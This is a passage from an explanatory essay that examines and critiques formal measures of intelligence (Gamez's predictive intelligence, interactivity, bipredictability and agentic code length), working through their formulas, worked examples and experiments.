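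K/L measures the complexity of the predictions, whether or not that complexity relates to the environment. The guesser's predictions are complex only because they are random, but the guesser still gets a high score because its accuracy falls by only about half while the complexity factor rises to its maximum.

Gamez suggests subtracting the match that a random distribution would obtain. The last column of the table does this, using an even-chance guess as the random distribution. The perfect predictor of the constant light now comes first, and the confident guesser has a large negative score. He notes that negative intelligence might be problematic, though scores on a test that deducts marks for wrong answers can also fall below zero. The subtraction also gives the agent that knows the coin is fair a score of 0, the same as an agent that assigns even chances out of ignorance. Their predictions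 are identical, so comparing predictions with outcomes in that environment could not distinguish them.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* handles easy and hard environments differently, by measuring how much of the total uncertainty in an interaction becomes predictability shared between the two sides. Random guesses about coin flips share no predictability with the flips, so the complexity of the guesses would not raise the guesser's score.

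Gamez uses the Hellinger distance to compare a prediction with the true distribution, but a tester who sees each situation only once has only one outcome to compare it with. If the tester treats that outcome as certain, an agent can score higher by overstating its confidence. An agent that correctly believes a reading will be 35 with probability 0.7, and reports this, gets an average match of 0.515. If it claims to be certain of 35, it gets 0.7. The code length used in compression, −log₂ p, doesn't have this fault, because it is infinite when an agent gives zero probability to something that then happens. To use the Hellinger distance properly, the tester has to observe the same situation many times or work out the true probabilities another way.

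### Several environments

The scores of an agent in different environments can't simply be added, because an agent would then double its intelligence by moving to a second environment almost identical to the first. Gamez multiplies the sum by a correction:

Pc = [ K(d₁d₂…dₙ) / (K(d₁) + K(d₂) + … + K(dₙ)) ] · Σ PIₑ

The string dₑ describes environment e, and PIₑ is the agent's score in e. K is now algorithmic complexity itself, which a tester would again estimate with a compressor. The numerator is the complexity of all the descriptions together, and the denominator is the sum of their separate complexities.

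If two environments are identical, the second description adds almost nothing to the first and the factor is about 1/2. An agent that scores 300 in each gets 300 in total. If the environments have nothing in common, the factor is about 1 and the total is 600. If each description takes 1,000 bits and the two together take 1,400, the factor is 0.7 and the total is 420. An agent that can predict very different environments therefore scores higher than one that can predict many versions of the same environment.

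The correction can also go wrong because it applies to the whole sum. Suppose the two identical environments have descriptions of 100 bits each, and the tester adds an unrelated third environment with a 10,000-bit description, in which the agent scores nothing. The factor rises from 100/200 to 10,100/10,200, or 0.99, and the total almost doubles, from 300 to 594. Correcting for each environment separately, by counting only the part of its description that the earlier ones don't already contain, would leave the total at 300. However, the result could then depend on the order of the environments if the agent scored differently in similar ones.

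Another difficulty is that the correction needs a string that describes each environment, but Gamez argues that no description of a room is neutral, and he doesn't say whose point of view to use. For example, two rooms that differ only in smell are one environment for the robot but two for the dog.

### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and methods) from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems). Someone who uses a memorised method to move one coloured face of a Rubik's cube is using crystallised intelligence, while adapting what they learned to a different puzzle takes fluid intelligence.

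Gamez calls Pc crystallised predictive intelligence, and defines fluid predictive intelligence as its rate of change:

Pf = dPc/dt

An agent whose Pc rises from 100 to 400 over 60 seconds has an average Pf of 5 per second. An agent that has learned everything there is to learn in its environments has a Pf of zero, and one that is forgetting has a negative Pf.

This captures learning, but it differs from the psychologists' idea in some ways. A very good learner that has already mastered a maze has the same Pf there as a machine that can't learn, so the tester has to measure it while it still has something to learn. An agent that starts with useful knowledge also has less to gain than a beginner. And since Pf is measured per unit of time, a robot that drives twice as fast can collect the same observations in half the time and get twice the score, even if it learns no more from each one.

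### The maze experiments

Gamez tested the 2021 measure on a simple simulated agent in several mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent can turn left or right or jump forward, and a jump into a wall fails. Three sensors detect whether the squares in front and to either side contain a wall, a reward or nothing, and a fourth detects the contents of the agent's own square. The agent uses its experience to predict its sensor readings after each action. If it has no experience of an action in a given situation, it gives every possible reading the same probability.

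The program first finds the true probabilities by switching off the agent's learning, making the agent try every movement in every location, and recording the readings that follow. Even in a maze that never changes, the same action after the same readings can have different results, because many squares look alike to four short-range sensors. If ten squares look the same, and a jump forward leads to another open square in seven of them and to a dead end in three, an agent that doesn't remember its route can do no better than predict 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that remembered its route could tell some of the squares apart, so it would have more distinct states and could be more certain in each.

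The program then switches learning on. As the agent explores, the program compares the agent's predictions with the true probabilities and calculates Pc continuously. To find Pf, it fits a smooth curve to Pc within a window of time and takes the slope at the centre of the window.

Gamez concludes that one can calculate both quantities in real time for small systems, and the experiment shows this. It is much weaker evidence that the quantities measure intelligence. Legg and Veness tested their measure on six agents whose order they thought they knew in advance, so it could have produced the wrong ranking. With one simple agent, the nearest equivalent is to check that Pc rises as the agent learns, which any reasonable measure of accuracy would show. The guessing problem also affects the start of the curve, because an agent that spreads its prediction evenly over a sensor's three possible readings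 already has a match of about 0.35 when the true result is certain.

The 2025 version keeps the hypothesis and the general method, but Gamez now sums the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment. He uses algorithmic complexity to adjust for both the predictions and the agent's umwelt, which is the environment as the agent perceives it. This fits the story of the three agents in one room better, since the complexity of a smell no longer matters for an agent that can't detect smells. He tested the new version on an agent with a body in a virtual maze and on an agent that predicts time-series data. The second agent has no body and no space to move through, so the two experiments cover more of the range of agents a universal measure would have to apply to than the maze alone would.

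Testing an agent in its normal environment is more practical than producing every distinct state. However, a dull environment is easier to predict, and an agent that can move has some choice about where it spends its time. If it settles in a dark corner, it can predict its readings almost perfectly. The adjustments for complexity have to be strong enough to cancel this advantage, which doesn't arise when a tester forces the agent through every distinct state.

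Gamez (2025) aims to rank people, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, as weight does, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as heavy as another. IQ has no such zero, so it doesn't make sense to call someone with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The details of the formula therefore matter more on a ratio scale. If an agent that knows nothing scores 0.459 per prediction by guessing, a score of zero doesn't mean an absence of predictive ability, and one can't interpret the ratio of two scores. Subtracting the score for guessing would put zero in roughly the right place.

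### Predicting oneself

Gamez raises a problem with agents that make their own predictions come true. A program could create many variables that each increase by 1 at every step, and predict all of them correctly. These predictions compress very well, so each variable adds little to the score. But the program can do the same in every environment, so a score of only 5 in each of 1,000 unrelated environments would still total 5,000.

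A more careful program could do much better in a single environment. Instead of counting, it could fill its variables from a pseudo-random number generator. Because the program runs the generator, it can predict every future value with certainty, so the match is always 1. No standard compressor will find the pattern, so K/L is also close to 1. A program of a few lines would then score close to the maximum for the number of predictions it makes, and it could add as many variables as its memory allowed. The trick would fail if K were the true algorithmic complexity, because a short program generates all the predictions, but true algorithmic complexity can't be computed.

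Gamez suggests measuring how strongly each internal state is connected to the environment, for instance by the information they share, and giving unconnected states less weight. This would deal with both programs, because neither a counter nor a pseudo-random generator depends on anything outside itself. He acknowledges that the tester would have to search combinations of internal states and environmental features to find the connections, and that the number of combinations could explode. The remedy would also exclude some real thinking. A mathematician who correctly predicts the result of a long calculation shows intelligence, although the result has no connection with anything in the room.

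### Which states count, and how many

To identify an agent's internal states, a tester must first decide what to measure. In a brain, one could measure single neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves or blood flow. In a computer, the program's named variables are the natural choice, but one could also measure the memory chips or the electromagnetic waves they give off. The tester must then sort the measurements into internal states, predictions and things to ignore, and different choices may give the same agent different scores.

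Gamez compares this with a problem in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi proposes considering every possible level of description and using the one that gives the highest value. Gamez thinks this is impossible because there are effectively infinitely many levels, though one could try many of them for a small system. He is less worried about the problem for intelligence than for consciousness, because he thinks consciousness is an objective property, which can't depend on an observer's choice of description, while intelligence may not be objective. If it isn't, an estimate based on a reasonable choice of states might be enough.

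That seems acceptable for comparing two versions of one program, where the same choice applies to both. It is harder to justify for comparing a dog with a language model, since nothing settles which of the dog's states correspond to which of the model's. The predictions may also be hard to obtain. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that people tend to predict in relative terms, such as a better harvest than last year's, while an AI model gives a number or a probability distribution. It suggests asking people for their predictions, or looking for the brain's responses to prediction errors. Those responses could show that something surprised the dog, but the formula needs the probability that the dog had given to each possible outcome.

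The number of states is another obstacle. An agent that remembers its last 20 yes-or-no readings can distinguish about a million sequences, and one that remembers 100 can distinguish about 10³⁰. Gamez accepts that testing every state will be impossible in practice in most situations, and suggests estimating the result from a sample, possibly with methods like those of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. Their methods score reward, so they would need to be adapted to score predictions. Any estimate would also be provisional, because the agent may predict well in an environment that nobody has tried.

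Scores would also become enormous for large systems, since the only upper limit on Pc is the ability to predict every particle in the universe, past and future. Gamez proposes taking a logarithm. In base 2, totals of 1,000 and 1,000,000 would become about 10 and 20. These numbers are more convenient, but the second system would have only twice the score of the first despite having a thousand times the total, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio scale.

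### Knowing that it will rain

Many people would object that intelligence also includes acting sensibly on predictions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. A purely predictive measure gives them the same score. In another example from the paper, you leave home 30 minutes before class, expecting a 30-minute walk, and after 20 minutes you are only halfway there. Prediction explains how you know you will be late, but not why you start to run. The paper also objects that weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent if prediction were enough.

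Gamez can easily accept the last point. He holds that intelligence is always relative to a set of environments, and he already credits machine-learning systems with superhuman predictive intelligence in their own areas and very low scores elsewhere. A weather model would score high on weather and close to zero on anything else. This is close to Legg and Hutter's view of Deep Blue.

The umbrella example is harder. The second person may not mind getting wet, in which case the difference is one of taste and a measure of intelligence should ignore it. If both people want to stay dry, the second may not have predicted that an umbrella would help. The measure can detect that if it includes predictions about the results of actions, as it does in the maze. But someone could know that it will rain and that umbrellas keep people dry, want to stay dry, and still leave without one.

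Some theorists try to cover this case by treating a goal as a prediction that the agent acts to fulfil. *On the universal definition of intelligence* describes a comedian who wants to slip and fall at the perfect moment, and who succeeds by making the fall match the prediction. Similarly, someone who predicts arriving dry will fetch an umbrella to make the prediction true. This reply doesn't work for Gamez's formula, which gives equal credit for any correct prediction. Someone who forgets the umbrella and correctly expects to arrive soaked scores as well as someone who expects to arrive dry and does.

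In the maze, an agent could learn to predict the result of every move without ever collecting a reward. To find a good route, it also has to search through long sequences of moves and compare where they lead. A tester could score "this route leads to the reward" as another prediction only after the agent had made it, and looking for routes worth predicting is a large part of the work. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) connects prediction more closely with action. It treats prediction as part of adaptive control in uncertain environments, and uses that view to distinguish biological intelligence from AI systems such as large language models.

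The fix in *On the universal definition of intelligence* is to add the ability to benefit from predictions, but a benefit counts only if it results from the agent's own prediction. A person who stays dry because a friend happened to bring an umbrella gets no credit. The paper also separates spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route to a museum in advance, from reactive prediction, such as noticing that an approaching car will hit you, whereas Gamez's sum treats both kinds alike. The paper suggests that plants and fungi are probably incapable of spontaneous prediction.

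Counting benefits would distinguish the two people in the rain, but a tester would have to define a benefit for a dog, a robot or a program that predicts time series. This difficulty led Gamez to give up reward. His measure avoids it by leaving out the choice of actions, so it is better suited to measuring how well an agent understands its surroundings than how intelligently it acts in them.

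## Interactivity: how far past behaviour predicts complex future behaviour

Gamez's measure covers an agent's predictions but not its actions. Interactivity, which Lewandowski and colleagues proposed in December 2025, combines an agent's observations and actions into one record and measures how much the past part helps to describe the future part. An agent scores high if its future behaviour is complex but a short program can compute it from the past. An agent that stays in a dark corner and predicts its sensor readings almost perfectly scores close to zero, because its future behaviour is too simple.

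Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures "a capability for continually adaptive behaviour"; they don't present it as a measure of intelligence. They call this claim a thesis rather than a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical. The idea comes from research on continual learning, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. Some researchers in that field hold that the world is always bigger than the agent, so no agent has the capacity for the best fixed way of behaving and every agent does better to keep adjusting. Experimenters often imitate this limit by capping the agent's memory or computing time, but Lewandowski's group wanted it to follow from the agent's place in the world.

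### The agent as part of a universal, local environment

As in Orseau and Ring's measure, the environment computes the agent. The environment must be universal, meaning it can run any program, and local, meaning every cell follows the same rule and its next state depends only on a finite set of cells. Conway's Game of Life has both properties. Because the environment is local, the agent can occupy a finite region of it.

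The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It consists of input cells, output cells and internal cells that hold its memory. At each step it reads an input x, produces an output y, and changes its internal state from θ to θ′:

y = π(x; θ)

θ′ = u(x; θ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions and u is its rule for updating its memory, which includes anything it learns.

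For this picture to be accurate, the input must include every outside cell that can affect the memory before the agent's next step. For a square of 100 by 100 Life cells, that means the 404 cells around it if the agent takes one step for every step of the grid, or 4,400 cells if the agent takes one step for every ten. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the input covers all of these cells, the agent is in the same position as an ordinary learning agent in an environment it can only partly observe. A slow agent therefore needs a much wider input, or its memory will change in ways that its observations don't account for.

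### The definition

The agent's behaviour at time t is the pair bₜ = (xₜ, yₜ), its input together with its output. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

where the future is the behaviour from bₜ to the end of the T steps and the past is everything before bₜ. This is the information that the past contains about the future, in the sense used earlier for any two strings. It is low if the future is simple, since K(future) is then small, and also if the future is complex but unrelated to the past, since the two terms are then about equal.

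K is defined relative to a reference machine, and Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as that machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice when all the agents live in one environment, but it doesn't help much when comparing agents in different environments, because the reference machine changes too. A Game of Life grid also has no built-in way to read a program or to signal that it has halted, so assigning actual values to K would require adding conventions for both.

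K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future from the past, and the formula does not include the agent's own predictions. The program can use patterns the agent could never detect, and it has access to the complete past, including everything the agent has forgotten.

### A copying agent in three environments

Suppose an agent receives one bit per step and immediately outputs the same bit. It has done this for 1,000 steps, and we want to measure its interactivity over the next 1,000. The record of those future steps contains 2,000 bits, but the outputs add almost nothing to its complexity because they repeat the inputs.

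| Input | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | a few dozen bits | a few dozen bits | about 0 |
| Fresh coin flips | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |
| The same 1,000 random bits as before | about 1,000 bits | a few dozen bits | nearly 1,000 bits |

Constant input leaves nothing complex to predict. Coin flips are complex, but the past doesn't help predict them. It does help when the environment repeats a random block, because a program with access to the past can copy the block instead of having to contain all of it.

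The agent is the same in all three cases, so the 1,000 bits come from the environment. An agent that always output 0 instead of copying its input would also score nearly 1,000 bits with the repeated block, because the definition counts inputs as part of the agent's behaviour. Even an object that does nothing therefore has high interactivity if its inputs are complex and repeat themselves.

### Checking the example against Theorem 1

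By Theorem 1, an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. For an agent with capacity C, the highest achievable interactivity lies between αC and C, where α is some fraction below 1. Both limits hold up to a constant that doesn't depend on the agent.

Interactivity has an upper limit of about C. K(future | past) can't be negative, so interactivity is at most K(future). The agent generates its own behaviour, so a description of the agent is enough to reproduce it, and K(future) is at most about C.

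The copying agent contradicts this. It needs hardly any memory, and a short program describes it completely. But if the environment repeats a random block of a million bits and the horizon is a million steps, the agent's interactivity is nearly a million bits. The constant can't make up the difference unless it grows with the block. The proof fails at the claim that the agent generates the behaviour, because the environment supplies the inputs. An agent generates the whole record only if its inputs are all its own outputs, and the argument works for such an agent.

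One could repair the definition by counting the complexity of the outputs when the inputs are already known:

K(future outputs | future inputs) − K(future outputs | future inputs, past)

The copying agent then scores about 0 in all three environments, since anyone who knows its inputs knows its outputs. The upper limit also holds again, because a program that contains the agent and its current memory can compute the outputs from the inputs. But the repaired formula gives an agent little credit for choosing its inputs. If a robot walks across town to reread a difficult book, it is partly responsible for the complexity of what it reads, and the formula leaves that out.

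Other researchers separate the agent's contribution by changing or removing the agent. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) compares the complexity of a world's output when a controller is running with its complexity when the controller's output is fixed at zero. If the copying agent's outputs have no effect on its surroundings, the two runs give the same inputs, so the agent gets no credit for them. But Ruffini's purpose is nearly the opposite, because a good controller makes the world's output simpler. A thermostat does this when it keeps a room at 20 degrees, which would lower its interactivity.

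Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, asks what makes part of a cellular automaton an individual that persists over time. The test replaces the contents of a region and checks whether the replacement can be recovered from a later region to within a few bits, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements. All complexities are conditional on the automaton's rule, so information the rule supplies is not counted as the individual's. If an agent copies a block that arrives from outside, changing the agent's internal cells would not change that block, so the block would not count as something the agent had passed on. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate these quantities for real data.

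### Capacity without adaptation

To prove the lower limit in Theorem 1, Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent that uses a fraction α of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent and the rest to store its history. At each step, the agent goes through all possible futures of length T and picks the output that leads to the most complex future still predictable from its stored history. They note that computing algorithmic complexity by trying every program would take more resources than the agent has, and they deal with this in the proof only by making α small enough.

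A much simpler agent achieves the same thing. A music box with a capacity of 10,000 bits could store a random tune of 9,000 high and low notes, use the remaining bits for its mechanism, and play the tune over and over. After it has played the whole tune once, its interactivity over the next 9,000 notes is close to 9,000 bits, nearly the maximum for its size.

The music box therefore confirms the lower limit, but it is a problem for the thesis because it never adapts, yet scores about as high as any agent of its capacity can. Lewandowski and colleagues also speculate that an agent that sustains a certain level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that earns reward. Although the music box has room to store another tune, it has no way of learning one.

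### Estimating interactivity with a compressor

To estimate interactivity, one could save the past and future as two files, add their separate compressed lengths, and subtract the compressed length of the two files joined. The result estimates how much information they share.

The choice of compressor matters even in the simplest case. gzip can replace the repeated 1,000-bit block with a reference of a few bytes, so its estimate would be close to 1,000 bits. LZ78 would encode the second copy in short phrases that take almost as many bits as the first, so its estimate would be close to zero.

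The file format also affects the result. gzip looks for repeated bytes, so it can detect a repeated block of 1,000 bits, which fills exactly 125 bytes. If the block had 1,001 bits, the second copy would start one bit later within its byte, so nearly every byte would differ and gzip would miss the repetition. Storing each bit as a separate byte avoids this, but then gzip can refer back only about 32,000 steps. gzip's fixed overhead also distorts the results for short records. Each file has at least 18 bytes of header and trailer, and the formula adds the sizes of two files and subtracts the size of a third. This leaves at least 18 extra bytes, so an agent copying fresh coin flips would appear to have an interactivity of at least 144 bits.

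Lewandowski and colleagues replace complexity with prediction error instead of using a compressor. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a compression-based estimate of interactivity. The closest later work is *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026), which compresses the behaviour of small embedded agents and separately measures how changes pass between them and their surroundings.

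Their environment is a ring of 210 black or white cells. Ten neighbouring cells follow one elementary rule and count as the agent, while the other 200 follow another rule. The researchers flip one cell and compare the next 32 steps with an identical run without the flip. X is the share of the cells outside the agent that change when the flip is inside, counting only the times at which a change could have arrived. Y is the equivalent share for changes that pass inwards. S measures how much of an internal change is still present inside the agent in the second half of the test, while the surroundings are held to their original course. The combined score is

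coupling = S × (X + Y)

which lies between 0 and 2. In a sample of 2,000 rule pairs, the median coupling was 0.0039, and 375 pairs had none at all.

An agent's compressed length can fall sharply while its coupling stays almost the same. In a run with rule 30 inside the agent and rule 2 outside, the agent's record compressed to about 396 bits (0.6183 per cell) at the start and about 89 bits (0.1396 per cell) after 512 steps. Each record covers ten cells for 64 steps. Coupling fell only from 0.0757 to 0.0727. Interactivity can't exceed the complexity of future behaviour, so a compression-based estimate of it from the agent's own cells would also have to be low by then, although the agent still responded to its surroundings about as much as before.

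LuValle and colleagues also built two controllers that had to reproduce a random bit despite some noise. One passed on the bit it sensed and succeeded 78.8% of the time, while the other reversed the bit and succeeded 21.2% of the time. Both transmitted the same amount of information at every stage. Interactivity couldn't distinguish them either, because reversing every output in a record takes only a few extra instructions, so the two records have almost the same complexity.

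### A frozen predictor and a learning predictor

In the practical version of interactivity, the agent itself takes the place of the universal computer. It has a predictor v, which estimates the sum of all its future behaviour, with each later step counting less by a factor γ. When the next behaviour b′ arrives after b, the predictor's error is

δ = b′ + γ · v(b′) − v(b)

This is called a temporal difference error. If the predictor is right, the new behaviour plus the discounted new prediction equals the old prediction, so the error is zero.

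Lewandowski and colleagues make two copies of the predictor. They freeze one, let the other keep learning, and run both on the same future behaviour. The practical score, which they call agent-relative interactivity, is

Î = Σ (δ_frozen² − δ_learning²)

with the sum running over the steps of the future. The frozen copy's errors replace K(future), and the learning copy's errors replace K(future | past).

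In an invented example with γ = 0, the predictor only has to guess the next action, and the agent's actions are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both copies start by guessing that each action will equal the one before. The frozen copy guesses 8, 4 and 2 for the last three actions, so its errors are 4, 2 and 1, and the squares add up to 21. The learning copy makes the same first error but then starts to expect smaller actions. If it guesses 3 and then 1.25, its squared errors add up to about 17.1, and the score is about 3.9. The score would have been zero if the actions had all been 8, because both copies would have been right every time. Learning would also have given no advantage if the actions had been random.

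Î is in units of squared error rather than bits, and it measures how much the agent gains by continuing to learn from now on. This differs from the original definition, K(future) − K(future | past), because the frozen copy starts with everything the agent has already learned. If the agent has learned a repeated block perfectly, neither copy makes any errors, so Î is zero where the definition gives nearly 1,000 bits. The music box would also score zero with a predictor that had learned its tune. Î is closer to what the thesis describes than the original definition is.

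### Theorem 2: why it doesn't pay to stop learning

Theorem 2 states that finite capacity limits agents that try to maximise this practical score, and that if these agents stop learning, they do worse than they could.

The argument about capacity resembles the proof of Theorem 1, with the addition that an agent can use only part of its capacity for prediction, because it also has to choose actions and update its memory. The argument again relies on the agent generating its own behaviour.

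The argument about learning treats the predictor separately from the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. If the predictor stops changing, the frozen copy and the learning copy are identical, so the score is immediately zero. This follows from the definition of the score, so it holds in a world of any size. If the policy stops changing, the agent's actions follow a fixed pattern, and the predictor can eventually have nothing left to gain, provided it is able to learn that pattern. A very simple predictor might have to keep adjusting forever to a complicated fixed policy, and the score could then stay above zero.

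For automata in general, the proof treats any change of internal state as learning, a definition broad enough to include the turning of a music box's cylinder. If an automaton's state never changes, it cannot use its rule for moving between states, so the upper limit on the complexity of its behaviour is much lower.

### Experiments with linear and nonlinear networks

In the experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent has no external environment and observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, the policy, turns each action into the next, and the program rescales the result so that the actions can't grow without limit. The predictor is linear, meaning that it multiplies the last action by a table of learned weights. At every step, the program does the following:

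1. Let the current policy generate the next ten actions without carrying them out.
2. Run a frozen copy and a learning copy of the predictor on these actions, and calculate the score from their errors.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to raise the score.
4. Carry out one action with the adjusted policy, and train the real predictor on it.

The policy has to find actions that the predictor can't predict yet but will be able to after a little learning. Once the predictor has learned them, they no longer have any value, so the policy has to find new ones.

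Some policies used ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. Their interactivity collapsed during training, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which leave out the ReLU step, sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed waves that changed slowly over time, so a fixed linear predictor could follow them briefly, but following them for longer required a predictor that kept learning. Adding depth to the linear networks raised their interactivity a lot but also made it oscillate more, while adding width raised it only slightly.

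Lewandowski and colleagues present the effect of depth as evidence that agents with more capacity sustain more interactivity. However, a stack of linear layers can compute only what one linear layer can, so the extra depth did not add to the behaviours available to the networks. Depth changes how fast such a network can alter its behaviour in training. The experiment therefore supports a link between interactivity and speed of adaptation, but it provides little evidence about capacity in the sense of Theorem 1, which is memory or the length of the agent's description.

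The training method may also partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. To adjust the policy, the program must trace each weight's effect through ten future actions and through the predictor's learning. A four-layer policy therefore trains like a 40-layer network, and such networks are often unstable. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. They tested no network with more than four layers, and their agents responded only to themselves. An agent in an external environment would also need a model of that environment to plan its actions, or some other way to estimate its future interactivity.

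### Bipredictability

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, published two months after the interactivity paper, also scores the relation between an agent and its environment, but uses Shannon information, which depends on probabilities. Its measure, bipredictability, is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the agent's observation, A is its action and S′ is the next observation. H is Shannon entropy, and MI is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing S and A saves when describing S′. MI can't exceed H(S′) or H(S) + H(A), so P is at most one half.

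P measures only how each step depends on the one before, while interactivity can depend on the whole past, so the two can differ widely for the copying agent. If the agent's input alternates between 0 and 1, each of the three entropies is one bit and the next input is certain, so P is 1/3, but interactivity is close to zero because the pattern is simple. If its input is a random block of 1,000 bits that it has already seen, interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits, but P is about zero because within the block a 0 is about as likely after a 1 as after a 0.

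*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* reports a P of about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for 21 trained agents that control a simulated running robot. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) attribute the lower value to choosing actions, which they say lowers P in any system. Much of the drop could come simply from how P is calculated. With no action, a perfectly predictable system whose S and S′ have equal entropy has a P of 1/2. Adding an action with the same entropy to the denominator lowers P to 1/3, even if the action is a copy of the observation.

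P may still be useful for detecting that something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the 21 agents in eight ways, such as by adding noise to their sensors or making gravity stronger. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 measurement windows, while monitoring reward detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184. The first method had four chances to detect each disturbance instead of one, because it raised an alarm when any of its four quantities left its normal range. Each quantity alone detected between 69% and 73%. The researchers did not separately test for false alarms, so some detections may have been accidental.

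## Agentic code length: the bits a system with tools still needs

Most AI agents in use today consist of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that supplies the model with tools, documents and instructions. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well an agent performs. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 92.3% in one harness and 69.8% in another, but GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses.

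In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) therefore score the whole system by how many bits it still needs to reconstruct a target, such as a chess game or the answer to a question. This number is the agentic code length, and lower is better. Unlike interactivity, which rewards an agent for complex behaviour, agentic code length counts only the information the system is missing.

Qin and Zhang say they are the first to apply the idea that compression is intelligence to agentic systems. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had already measured part of such a system in bits: how much information about a document remains when one model summarises it for another. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per word or word fragment as the version with 1.5 billion. Their measure covers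 only the communication between two models, whereas agentic code length covers everything the system does.

### The protocol

A sender knows the target x and wants a receiver to reconstruct it from a short message. Both also know the task description c, for example a question whose answer is x. The receiver has a system

A = (P, M, E)

where P is a program, M is the set of models it can query, and E is the set of tools and other environment interfaces, such as a search engine or a compiler. The sender has a system too. Each has a budget that limits its running time, model calls, memory or cost, and the sender's is usually larger because it may try many messages before choosing one. The full protocol is

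Π = (Aₑ, A_d, Cₑ, C_d, O)

with e for the encoder (the sender), d for the decoder (the receiver) and C for the budgets. O is the standard for an acceptable reconstruction. It consists of observations o, and an output y is acceptable if o(y) = o(x) for every one of them. If the observations include every letter of a story, only an exact copy will do. If they include only the characters and the ending, many different stories are acceptable.

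The code length L(x|c) is the number of bits in the message. It doesn't include the task description, the models or the tools. The system's score is its average code length over the targets in a stated distribution.

### What a component is worth

The value of a component g is the number of bits it saves:

Δ = (average code length without g) − (average code length with g)

The number of bits a tool saves depends on what the system already contains. Suppose a system needs 10 bits to encode a chess move. Adding only a list of legal moves would reduce this to 6 bits, and adding only a chess engine that ranks the legal moves would reduce it to 4. With both, the system still needs 4 bits, because the engine already excludes illegal moves. The list therefore saves 4 bits if we add it before the engine and none if we add it afterwards. The engine saves 6 bits if we add it before the list and 2 if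 we add it afterwards. The total saving is 6 bits in either order.

Components can also depend on each other. A search engine that returns only web addresses is useless without a tool that opens the pages, so whichever we add second gets all the credit.

A standard solution is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. *AgentSHAP* (2025) uses it to rate tools by their effect on an agent's response. In the chess example, the list gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2 bits and the engine gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 bits. This divides the credit fairly, but a developer deciding whether to remove the list from the finished system needs to know what the list adds when the engine is already there, which is zero bits.

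Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, measuring answer quality rather than bits. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia passages. With a small Llama model, adding self-evaluation to a system with tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193, but adding it to a system that also had step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference (0.215 to 0.220). The order in which components were added had a modest effect overall, since a formula that gave each component one fixed value explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 combinations.

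### Transmitting a seed

Qin and Zhang use arithmetic coding when only an exact copy is acceptable. This takes −log₂ p bits for a target to which the model gives probability p. When many outputs are acceptable, they use seed coding, because specifying one of them word by word would waste bits.

A language model usually chooses its words with a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same output if the model, the settings and the tools' responses are the same. The sender tries seeds 0 to N − 1 and, if one leads to an acceptable output, transmits that seed in log₂ N bits, rounded up. Otherwise, the sender uses arithmetic coding to send the original target. One more bit, the selector, indicates which method the receiver should use.

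With 1,024 seeds, encoding a success takes 10 bits for the seed number and 1 for the selector, or 11 in total. If the fallback takes 80 bits, encoding a failure takes 81, including the selector. A system that succeeds on 90% of targets then has an average code length of 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 81 = 18 bits, while one that succeeds on 60% averages 39 bits.

The number of seeds also affects the result. The table assumes that one output in 500 is acceptable.

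| Seeds tried | Bits for a success | Chance that every seed fails | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 88% | 72.1 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 13% | 20.0 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 0.03% | 13.0 |
| 16,384 | 15 | almost 0 | 15.0 |

Adding seeds helps until the longer seed numbers add more bits than the extra successes save. Giving every seed number the same length is also slightly wasteful, because low numbers are more likely to be the first success. In *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding*, Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in which the sender transmits the number of the first accepted sample with a variable-length code. In this example, such a code would need about 10.4 bits on average for the seed number, instead of the 12 bits that a fixed-length code needs for 4,096 seeds.

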